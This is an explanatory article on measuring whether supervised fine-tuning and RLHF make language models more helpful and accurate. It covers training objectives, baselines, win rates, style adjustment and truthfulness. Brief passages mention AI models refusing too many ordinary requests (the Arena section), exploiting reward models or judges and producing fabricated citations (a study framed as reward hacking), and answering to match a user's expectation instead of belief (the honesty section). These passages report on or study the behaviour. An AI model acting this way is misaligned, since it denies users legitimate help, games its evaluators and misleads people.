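# Evaluating whether supervised fine-tuning or RLHF improves helpfulness and factual accuracy

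## The models being compared and what counts as an improvement

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is to follow a given passage. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the passage and computing again. Developers train such a model in stages. The largest stage, pretraining, uses text gathered mostly from the internet and produces a base model. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers to prompts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it learns to produce answers that people are likely to prefer.

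Developers use supervised fine-tuning and RLHF hoping to make answers more helpful, and often more accurate. These are different properties, since an answer can be clear, polite and on topic but still wrong. Testing for either one means comparing models, and the result depends heavily on which models are compared and how they are questioned.

### How the stages work

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in a passage. It treats a question like any other text. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on post-training, illustrates the result with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush, then adds text about the governor of Florida, some dated news items and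 a search query. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives Bush's name and his dates in office and stops. Both outputs contain the same fact, so a grader who scored the first one lower would be penalizing its form.

SFT works on the form directly. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of post-training, give its loss (the quantity that training drives down), which in slightly adapted notation is

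$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the example answer to it, $D$ is the dataset of such pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that dataset. The model's parameters are $\phi$, and $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives the whole answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. The loss falls as the example answers become more probable. It has no term for truth, so training makes mistaken example answers more probable in the same way as correct ones.

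RLHF needs a score for answers and a way to train on that score. The standard example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors, or labelers, after a screening test. The labelers wrote example answers for SFT and, for a larger set of prompts, ranked several answers from best to worst. Most of those prompts came from customers who had been trying earlier versions of the model.

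| Step | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | labelers 11,295; customers 1,430 | an example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | labelers 6,623; customers 26,584 | a ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | customers only | nothing |

A ranking of $K$ answers contains $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Its loss is

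$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the labeler preferred, $y_l$ the one that lost, $D$ now the set of comparisons, $\theta$ the reward model's own parameters and $r_\theta(x,y)$ its score. The function $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ turns a difference in scores into a predicted probability that the labeler picks $y_w$. If the two scores are equal, that probability is 50% and the pair contributes a loss of 0.69. A lead of two points for the preferred answer means 88% and a loss of 0.13. If the losing answer is two points ahead, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the scores back towards the labeler's order.

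The formula uses only differences between scores, so a reward has no absolute meaning. OpenAI shifted the scale so that the labelers' own example answers averaged zero. The reward predicts which answer labelers would choose, and they chose according to OpenAI's instructions. For the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but it reversed that order for its final evaluations. A reward model fitted to the training rankings could easily score a useful answer containing an error above a correct but less useful one.

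In the reinforcement learning step the model writes an answer to a customer's prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable in small steps. OpenAI ran 256,000 such rounds. What the algorithm tries to maximise is

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{own}}\big[\,r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\,\text{drift}(x,y)\,\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pre}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(x)\big]$$

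with

$$\text{drift}(x,y) = \log \pi_\phi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$$

The model in training is now $\pi_\phi$. The first average, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{own}}$, runs over prompts and the answers this model generates. $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model it started from, which stays frozen. The drift is zero when both models give an answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model gives the answer a higher probability than the old one does. Its average over answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

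The coefficient $\beta$ controls the size of the penalty for drifting, and OpenAI set it to 0.02. If training has made every token in a 200-token answer 10% more probable, the penalty is $0.02 \times 200 \times \ln 1.1$, or about 0.4. If every token has become twice as probable, the penalty is about 2.8, which is more than enough to cancel a two-point gain in reward. The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned from a limited set of answers and can be badly wrong about text unlike them. Without the penalty, training may settle on text that scores highly but that no labeler would choose.

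The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text. It is an average $\mathbb{E}_{\text{pre}}$ over passages $x$ of that text, with a weight $\gamma$ of 27.8. OpenAI added it after scores on public reading-comprehension tests fell in early runs. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives plain PPO, while InstructGPT normally refers to the version with the term.

### What has changed since 2022

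Post-training now has more steps and more kinds of reward. The RLHF Book divides a current pipeline into SFT, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer against a known result. For preference tuning, many open releases use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. A language model can also judge the answers in place of a person. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for post-training an open base model, puts the stages with checkable rewards early and those with model judges late, so that the model has less time to learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

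As a result, labels such as "aligned" no longer reliably indicate how a model was trained. *Coopshift* (2026) compares a base, an SFT and an "aligned" checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) in each of seven model families. The aligned checkpoint comes from DPO in four families, from RLHF in InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade, and from group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath. GRPO is a variant of PPO that rates each answer against others to the same prompt. A finding about InstructGPT's RLHF may not hold for a model whose preference step was DPO, even if both developers call their models aligned.

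### Improvement as a difference between two models

To claim that a training step improves a model is to claim a difference between two models that share everything except that step. Let $S$ be a score on a fixed test, say the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly. The effect of RLHF is then the score after RLHF minus the score after SFT. A comparison of the base model with the finished one gives a sum:

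$$S_{\text{RLHF}} - S_{\text{base}} = (S_{\text{SFT}} - S_{\text{base}}) + (S_{\text{RLHF}} - S_{\text{SFT}})$$

Comparing only the base model with the finished model doesn't show how much of the change came from SFT and how much from RLHF. Suppose, with invented figures, that the base model gets 40% right and the finished model 50%. With the same ten-point gain overall, RLHF could have lowered accuracy by five points, if the SFT model got 55%, or raised it by twelve, if the SFT model got 38%.

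SFT can account for most of the improvement from post-training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports how often OLMo-2-7B, an open model with a public checkpoint for every stage, fails to recall information from its prompt. The base model failed 194 times in 400, the SFT model 58 times, the DPO model 49 times and the final RLVR model 48 times. Post-training reduced the number of failures by 146, and 136 of that reduction came from SFT. Someone who compared only the base and final models might have credited reinforcement learning with the whole improvement.

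Comparing the stages requires a checkpoint from each, and many developers do not release them. Alibaba's widely used Qwen 3 Instruct has no intermediate checkpoints available after SFT, so *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of factual reliability, uses Olmo 3 to examine the stages separately. Closed commercial models come without even a base version, which is why Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, restricted the main tests to open models. Among closed models, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of post-training from other differences between models, because none is available both with and without post-training.

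Even with a full set of checkpoints, the difference between two public ones doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because each stage also has its own data, learning rate and length of training. For example, InstructGPT's SFT baseline was trained on the example answers for 16 passes, and OpenAI chose the final version by its reward-model score. The reinforcement learning runs started from a different SFT model, trained for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Comparing InstructGPT with the published SFT baseline therefore measures the effect of reinforcement learning plus a change of starting point. This mismatch may well be harmless, and perhaps even understates the benefit of reinforcement learning, since the baseline was tuned more heavily for labelers' approval. A clean estimate would compare InstructGPT with the checkpoint from which its reinforcement learning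 began.

The effect of a training stage also depends on what came before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model raised both the chance of a correct answer in one attempt and the chance of at least one correct answer in 32. After SFT, it mostly sharpened the model's existing distribution of answers. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), where the task was finding items on a computer screen, reinforcement learning added little to an SFT model that was already strong and considerably more to SFT models trained on other datasets. The gain from RLHF can therefore be stated only for a given recipe applied to a given SFT model.

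Controlled training runs give better evidence of what causes a difference between models. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the same reinforcement learning run to two starting checkpoints that were prepared differently, using the same 17,000 or so mathematics problems and the same evaluation settings. Any difference in the results must therefore come from the starting checkpoints. Testing the effect of the reward would mean keeping the starting checkpoint, prompts and number of updates the same and changing only the reward. Naboulsi identifies this as the missing experiment, because fabricated citations rose steeply with post-training in that study, but learning to follow instructions could explain the rise just as well as a flaw in the reward.

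### The choice of baseline

A base model can fail to answer a question because it lacks the knowledge or because it continues the text instead of answering. OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 a hand-picked prompt, in French, asking for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. That is a sensible continuation, since writing exercises often follow one another on the internet, but it is very little evidence of whether the model can write a story.

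A few-shot prompt removes much of the ambiguity. It places several worked examples of a request and its answer before the real request, so that the likeliest continuation is another answer. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3, at the same size, 85 ± 3% of the time, and 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. Counting 50% as no difference, the prompt cut InstructGPT's lead from 35 points to 21, a reduction of two-fifths with no change to either model's parameters.

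To choose the prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted their two best prefixes, and the one with the highest reward-model score was used. A longer search, with more than four candidates, might have narrowed the lead further, but it is hard to attribute the remaining 21 points to confusion about the task.

The models can reasonably be compared with either a bare prompt or a few-shot prompt, depending on the purpose. The bare prompt measures the gain for a customer who types a request and expects an answer. The few-shot prompt comes closer to measuring what training adds beyond what a careful user could get from the base model, and it is the better comparison for claims about knowledge or accuracy.

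Giving both models the same prompt is a reasonable default, which *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) adopts for fairness, but it can still put the base model at a disadvantage. The shared prompt is usually the one from the reinforcement learning run, and it may suit the base model badly. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the Qwen2.5-Math base models answer mathematics questions well without a template (the fixed wording and markers around a question) and that adding one lowered their performance. Part of the gain from reinforcement learning then came from recovering that lost performance. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in seven widely read reinforcement learning papers with the official scores for the same models. The papers had substantially under-reported the starting scores, and in most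 of them it was unclear what the new method had improved. It is safer to report the base model's score twice, once with the shared prompt and once with the best prompt found in a search of stated size.

A base model that misreads the task can also seem more accurate than it is. In Naboulsi's experiments, OLMo-2's 13-billion-parameter base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, against 76% for the final model of the same family. Because the base model cited so rarely, its low rate of fabrication doesn't show that it avoids inventing citations.

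### What else has to stay the same

The remaining conditions are the test prompts, system prompt, sampling settings, length limit, tool access, and the program that parses the answers. Each can produce a difference as large as those reported in training studies.

The test prompts should come from outside the training data, and their style matters. OpenAI kept test customers separate from training customers. Its researchers also suspected that prompts written for InstructGPT would put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got similar results. Wording made a larger difference in Naboulsi's tests. When the questions were asked neutrally, an estimated 9% of base models' answers and 34% of post-trained models' answers contained a citation that was invented or did not support the claim. When the prompt asked for at least two citations,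 the figures were below 1% and 74%. The gap grew from 25 points to 73, so a single prompt can give a misleading idea of its size, even when all the models receive the same one.

The system prompt is text that the operator or the software places ahead of the user's message, often unseen. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, wanted a plain prompt with no request about format and found that the default system message of Qwen2.5-Math-7B already asks for the final answer in a typeset box, which is where many scoring programs look for it. Lyu compared four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and its successor from reinforcement learning on mathematics. On multiple-choice tests from other subjects, the usual scoring programs showed an average gain of 22.5 points. The gain was only 4.0 points when Lyu scored both models' outputs with one program that also accepts answers in running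 text, because the base models had stated most of their answers in plain sentences. On a 32-billion-parameter pair from a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from format, so the size of the distortion has to be measured case by case.

Sampling settings determine how the program picks each token. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable one; at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. Training that concentrates a model's probabilities usually makes it less sensitive to a high temperature than its predecessor, so the setting can create or hide a difference between the two models. Because single samples vary, Yang (2026) drew eight answers per problem from every model at the same temperature in *What Outcome RL Buys*.

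Yang studied how limits on answer length affect comparisons between 20 models trained with rewards for correct final answers and the reasoning models they started from, using physics and mathematics problems. At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score, up or down, came from whether the model finished its answer within the limit. On one group of problems, chosen because reinforcement learning had helped there under the tighter limit, the starting models scored 0.44 and the trained models 0.68. With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 0.80. A tight limit can instead hurt the trained model. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, which learned to write longer answers, finished 65% of its answers within about 2,000 tokens, while its base model finished 98%.

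Access to tools can affect accuracy more than all of these factors. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tests a model that can interact with an environment before it answers. On comparison questions, the same trained model was right on 8.3% of first attempts without interaction and 28.9% with one round of interaction. If an assistant is allowed to look things up and the base model it is compared with is not, the difference in accuracy is largely due to the lookup.

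## Helpfulness and what preference ratings measure

Most of the evidence that SFT or RLHF makes a model more helpful comes from having people or model judges choose between two answers. These preferences are quick to collect and easy to turn into a score. But researchers use "helpful" to mean several things, and a model can improve on one without improving on the others.

### Four meanings of helpfulness

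An answer can be helpful in that it follows the instruction, that a hired rater prefers it to another answer, that the person who asked prefers it, or that it leaves that person better able to do the task. The same answer can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. Suppose someone asks for a spreadsheet formula that adds up the sales for March, with an explanation of at most three sentences. The model replies in a friendly tone with a formula and a clear three-sentence explanation. But the formula has the wrong end date, so it also counts the sales of 1 April. It runs without an error and produces a believable total.

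The answer follows instructions well, since it attempts the right task and keeps to the length limit. OpenAI's labelers recorded both of these with yes-or-no questions, separately from overall quality. A rater would probably prefer the answer to a bare formula with the correct date, unless the rater ran both. The person who asked might notice that the total looks high, or might thank the model and move on. The answer clearly fails only on the last meaning of helpfulness, because the sales report now contains a wrong number, and the person might have done better adding up the column by hand.

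In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. They sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were merely too short or ungrammatical.

Raters and users can also want different things. Ouyang and colleagues used labelers' preferences as their main measure of helpfulness, but warned that the labelers had not written the prompts and might misread what a user intended. The labelers also could not see where an answer would be used. Many prompts came from customers building products for other people, and those customers' interests may differ from their users'. For example, a company might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible.

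Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, comes closer to measuring the preference of the person who asked. Visitors type their own prompts, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They know what they meant, but they vote straight after reading, so their votes can't reflect what happens when they use the answer.

### Win rates, ratings and the Bradley–Terry model

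A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's, usually with a tie counted as half a win. It depends on the opponent and does not measure how good either model is in absolute terms. If one model's answers all deserve 3 out of 7 and the other's all deserve 2, the better model has a win rate of 100%.

Average ratings on a fixed scale show the general level of quality and the size of a difference between models, which win rates do not. OpenAI's labelers scored each answer from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) before ranking the answers to a prompt. Suppose one model scores 7 on half the prompts and 4 on the rest, while another always scores 5. The first model's win rate is 50%, but its average score is half a point higher. However, raters use the scale differently, and the step from 2 to 3 may not mean the same as the step from 6 to 7. In OpenAI's evaluation,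 average ratings and win rates largely agreed.

To rank many models from pairwise choices, researchers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model a single strength $s$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that appeared in the reward model's loss. A reward model applies the same formula to individual answers, while a leaderboard applies it to whole models. The odds of a win, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, are then $e^{s_A - s_B}$. Leaderboards often convert the difference to the Elo scale used in chess, on which 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one:

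$$\text{Elo difference} = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{P}{1-P}$$

InstructGPT's 71% win rate over GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt gives odds of 0.71/0.29, or 2.45. The difference in strength is $\ln 2.45$, or about 0.90, which equals about 156 Elo points. The margin of error of ±4 percentage points gives a range of 123 to 191 Elo points. The 85% win rate over GPT-3 without the few-shot prompt gives odds of 5.67, or about 301 Elo points.

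The model also predicts the result of comparisons that nobody has run, because the odds multiply along a chain of opponents. To check this, we can use OpenAI's published comparisons of its largest SFT model with InstructGPT and with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on two public collections of language tasks, T0 and FLAN. InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with the SFT model, and the T0 version won 26.8%. InstructGPT's odds against the SFT model were therefore 2.76, and the SFT model's odds against T0 were 2.73. Multiplying them gives 7.5, which predicts that InstructGPT would beat T0 88% of the time. In the direct comparison, it won 79 ± 4%. For FLAN, the prediction is 87% and the direct result was 78 ± 4%.

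The predictions are about nine points too high in both cases. Differences in the prompts or labelers may explain some of the error, but a single number per model may also be too simple, since one model can be better at stories and another at summaries. Comparing the SFT and RLHF models directly is a safer way to find out what RLHF adds than inferring the difference from their results against a third model.

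### InstructGPT's results in 2022

In InstructGPT's best-known result, labelers preferred the answers of its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. At every size, GPT-3 with a bare prompt did worst, followed by GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, the SFT model, and the models trained with reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over the SFT model is the most useful figure for separating the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning, although it also reflects InstructGPT's different SFT starting point.

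A model trained on some people's choices might please only those people. OpenAI therefore hired a second group of labelers who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. The researchers also divided their labelers into five groups and repeatedly trained a reward model on four of them, leaving out a different group each time. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labelers in the group left out 69.6% of the time. Both tests suggest that the preferences were not peculiar to a few individuals. But the second group of labelers came from the same contracting firms as the first, so their result is better evidence about other contractors than about the people who use the model.

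InstructGPT also kept its lead on prompts customers had written for GPT-3, although the version with the pretraining term did slightly worse at the larger sizes. OpenAI left few-shot GPT-3 out of this comparison because customers had worded those prompts to suit GPT-3.

The published win rates combine helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Labelers in the final evaluations were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but they could still choose a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. InstructGPT's wins under these priorities count in its favour because its reward model was trained on rankings that put helpfulness first. But a labeler who did not test the spreadsheet formula could have chosen it under either set of instructions.

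Labeling instructions can also influence how a model writes. OpenAI asked its labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the researchers suspected this was partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. In one hand-picked example, someone asks what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, and InstructGPT replies that nobody can predict it accurately.

The mix of prompts also affects what a win rate measures. In the reward model's data, 45.6% of the customer prompts asked for a piece of text and another 11.2% asked for ideas, while about 18% involved answering questions or classifying something. A high win rate on such a mix is good evidence that labelers liked the answers, but much weaker evidence that the model's factual claims became more accurate, because it can come mainly from better writing.

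### How length and formatting raise win rates

OpenAI told its raters to mark down rambling answers, but longer answers usually win in preference data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, examined almost 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of winners and 32% of losers. The gaps were generally wider when GPT-4 was the judge. In data from AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, winners averaged 325 words and losers 239, and bold text appeared in 43% of winners and 17% of losers.

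These gaps don't prove that length or formatting caused the preference, because longer answers may contain more useful material. To separate the effect of each feature from that of the content, Zhang and colleagues removed only that feature from answers that had it, making 200 pairs per feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs and the version with a list in about 76%. A judge that ignored formatting would have preferred each version in about half the pairs. The test covered GPT-4 and open reward models but not human voters, for whom the averages are the only evidence, and weaker evidence than this test.

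Reward models can learn a preference for particular formatting from very little data. Zhang and colleagues trained one on preference data from which they had removed every example with lists, and it chose the version with a list 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the answer with a list always won, equal to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. When they used biased reward models to choose training pairs for DPO, the resulting model used more of the favoured formatting.

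*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests more directly how much of RLHF's apparent benefit comes from length. The researchers used PPO to train SFT versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to questions. Stack contains technical questions, with votes from a public forum as the preferences. RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated good and bad replies.

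The researchers sorted the answers into groups of similar length, each 20 tokens wide, and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. This gives the part of the gain that did not come from writing more. They also repeated the training with a reward that depended only on length,

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $L$ is a target length. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of exactly that length earns 1 and an answer half as long earns 0.5, whatever either of them contains.

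| Preference data | Average tokens, SFT | Average tokens, PPO | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate over SFT, learned reward | Win rate over SFT, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Training with a reward that ignored the content of answers produced about the same win rates as training with one learned from preferences. However, the win rates came from simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which may favour long answers. The experiment shows that this widely used evaluation could not distinguish the two kinds of training, though people reading the same answers might have.

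Length alone does not explain the win rates. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. Those answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while answers from the model trained on the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so the training must have changed something besides length. The researchers suggest that the penalty for drifting from the SFT model kept the model from reaching the target length through repetition and padding, so it wrote more descriptively instead. Without the penalty, answers averaged 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

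Much of the bias toward longer answers seems to arise in the reward model. In the WebGPT data, people chose the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, but the reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with length. PPO then optimized those scores.

RLHF does not have to produce longer answers. Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. PPO then produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's. Simulated annotators preferred these answers to those from standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, though, a reward model trained on balanced data predicted people's choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. So balancing works only if the preference data contains something other than length that a reward model can learn.

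### Adjusting win rates for style

If the models to be compared differ in style, a regression can estimate how much style contributed to their win rates and remove that part. AlpacaEval uses 805 fixed instructions. A model judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model and reports how probable it is that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of those probabilities is the win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. Their regression extends the Bradley–Terry formula. In adapted notation,

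$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(s_m - s_b + w\tanh\frac{\Delta}{\text{sd}(\Delta)} + (a_m - a_b)\,d_x\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ the baseline, $\Delta$ the difference in length between their answers and $\text{sd}(\Delta)$ its standard deviation. The weight $w$ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so making an already long answer longer has little further effect. The last term accounts for each instruction's difficulty $d_x$, which may affect models differently.

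To get the adjusted win rate, the researchers fit the regression, set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over the instructions. For example, suppose the difficulty term is zero, a model's strength is 0.4 below the baseline's, its length weight is 0.8, and its answers are one standard deviation longer. The length term adds $0.8 \times \tanh 1 \approx 0.61$, which gives a predicted win rate of 55%. Without the length term, the predicted win rate is 40%.

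The raw score was easy to manipulate. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4, scored 50% against itself by definition, but 22.9% when prompted to be concise and 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible. The length adjustment narrowed this range to 41.9% to 51.6%. Commercial models, which often wrote shorter answers, generally rose in the rankings after the adjustment, and the largest falls were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues considered this consistent with open developers having exploited the benchmark's bias toward longer answers.

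The adjustment also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The adjusted score is therefore a better substitute for human votes, but human voters also reward length, so close agreement with them does not prove that the adjustment removed the effects of style.

*Does style matter?* (2024), by Arena's operator LMSYS, applies a similar method to the human votes. Its regression includes the differences between the two answers in token length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each difference is divided by the total for the two answers. A 20-token gap therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where it is a third of the total, than between answers of 500 and 520, where it is about 2%.

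Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with lists tend to be long. With all four terms included, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

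GPT-4o-mini's high original rank surprised many people. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, which is based on reading individual comparisons with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attributes the rank partly to GPT-4o-mini's distinctive use of lists and line breaks and partly to Claude refusing too many requests. Needless refusals are failures to help, and none of the four style terms accounts for them.

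An adjustment can also remove real gains in quality. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step. The explanation makes the answer longer and may also make it better, but the regression cannot separate the two effects on preference. LMSYS described its analysis as observational and wanted to follow it with randomized trials of length and formatting. A later extension, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adds the number of emojis and a five-step scale of sentiment from very negative to very positive. A comparison of an SFT model with its RLHF successor should give both the raw and the adjusted win rate, because a gain that disappears after adjustment may have come from length alone or from explanations that people needed.

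### Whether style is part of helpfulness

These adjustments treat style as a distraction from the quality of an answer. In *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to the RLHF Book, Lambert argues that style is part of what makes an answer valuable, just as people buy new books that retell familiar material because they value how it is told. Lambert notes that the Llama 3 Instruct models did very well in Arena, a result widely attributed to their being more succinct, clever and fun than other models of their time. On this view, RLHF would be valuable even if it only made models more enjoyable to use.

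Lambert compares how Tülu 3 70B explains RLHF after SFT and then after DPO. The SFT model writes four paragraphs of plain prose. The DPO model gives similar information but adds numbered points, bold labels and separate lists of applications and challenges. Its answer is also longer, even though the training used a form of DPO designed to control length. A reader looking for one fact might find it faster in the DPO model's answer, but a reader who wanted a short explanation would have more to read.

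Lambert defends some gains in win rate, but he says many developers pushed preference training too far and published misleading or meaningless scores. Alibaba reported that DPO improved its early Qwen models in human preference tests but lowered their benchmark scores. *Style Outweighs Substance* finds no correlation between the preferences of model judges and more concrete measures of alignment. Lambert cites Starling Beta, which rose ten places in Arena after PPO, as a better example of preference training. Its answers became longer, but he judges that the extra length helped the people rating them.

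The source of the preference data is another reason for caution. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2*, an earlier version of Lambert's argument, points out that GPT-4 had chosen the winning answers in most of the open datasets popular then. Those answers tended to come from OpenAI's models or resemble their output, so training on these pairs made models more likely to write in that style. The style a model learned from such data partly reflected GPT-4's preferences, and reflected its users' preferences only indirectly.

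Lambert's argument is strongest when helpfulness means that the user likes the answer, since enjoyment is then part of what is being measured, and weaker when helpfulness means getting something done. In Zhang and colleagues' pairs, GPT-4 strongly preferred bold text. That preference looks like a bias if readers gain nothing from bold text, but would be reasonable if it helped them find what they needed. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because it did not measure what readers did with the answers.

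### Measuring whether users succeed

None of the preference experiments above measured whether users completed their tasks. OpenAI's labelers judged answers to other people's requests, Arena's visitors vote on what they have read, and the experiments on length relied largely on model judges. A randomized trial would measure task completion directly. Researchers would give people tasks with checkable results, such as producing the correct March sales total, and randomly assign each person to the SFT model, the RLHF model or no assistant. They would then compare the share of people in each group who got the right result. The group without an assistant is necessary because a convincing wrong answer can leave people worse off than no answer.

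Such trials need many participants. In a hypothetical trial, 110 of 200 people succeed with the SFT model and 120 of 200 with the RLHF model. The gain is five percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +15. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 55% to 60%, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group. Preference tests need far fewer participants because one rater can compare many pairs of answers, and both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt.

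The trial should also collect ratings from the same people, preferably before they learn whether their result was correct. If the RLHF model earned higher ratings and more people succeeded with it, preference tests could reasonably replace trials on similar tasks. If only the ratings rose, the model would have become more pleasant to use without helping more people succeed. Recording how long each person took would help settle the argument about style, because clear formatting might let people finish sooner even if the same number succeed.

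## Factual accuracy and how benchmarks score it

Unlike win rates and ratings, factual benchmarks check whether a model's answers are correct by comparing them with reference answers or published sources. Benchmarks differ in what they count as accurate and in how they score a model that declines to answer, and either difference can reverse the ranking of two models.

### Truthfulness and related properties

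A model is truthful when what it states matches how the world is. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a set of short factual questions, includes one about when the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born. A model that gives the benchmark's answer, 24 June 1896, is truthful.

Faithfulness is agreement with a text the model was given. If a user asks for a summary of an article that misprints 1896 as 1986, a summary that repeats the error is faithful but untruthful. Correcting the year would make the summary truthful, but it would no longer be faithful to the article.

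Honesty means saying what one believes, even if the belief is wrong. If training had led a model to believe that Racim was born in 1898, it would be honest to give that year, although the correct year is 1896. If it said 1896 only because the user seemed to expect that year, the answer would be correct but dishonest.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, so measuring it takes many answers. A model that states 70% confidence in each of 100 dates and gets 70 right is well calibrated, although 30 of the dates are false. If it got all 100 right at the same stated confidence, it would be more truthful but badly calibrated.

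An answer is informative to the extent that it tells the person what they wanted to know. If someone asks when Racim was born, "in the nineteenth century" is true, and a model could honestly be very sure of it, but it doesn't give the date.

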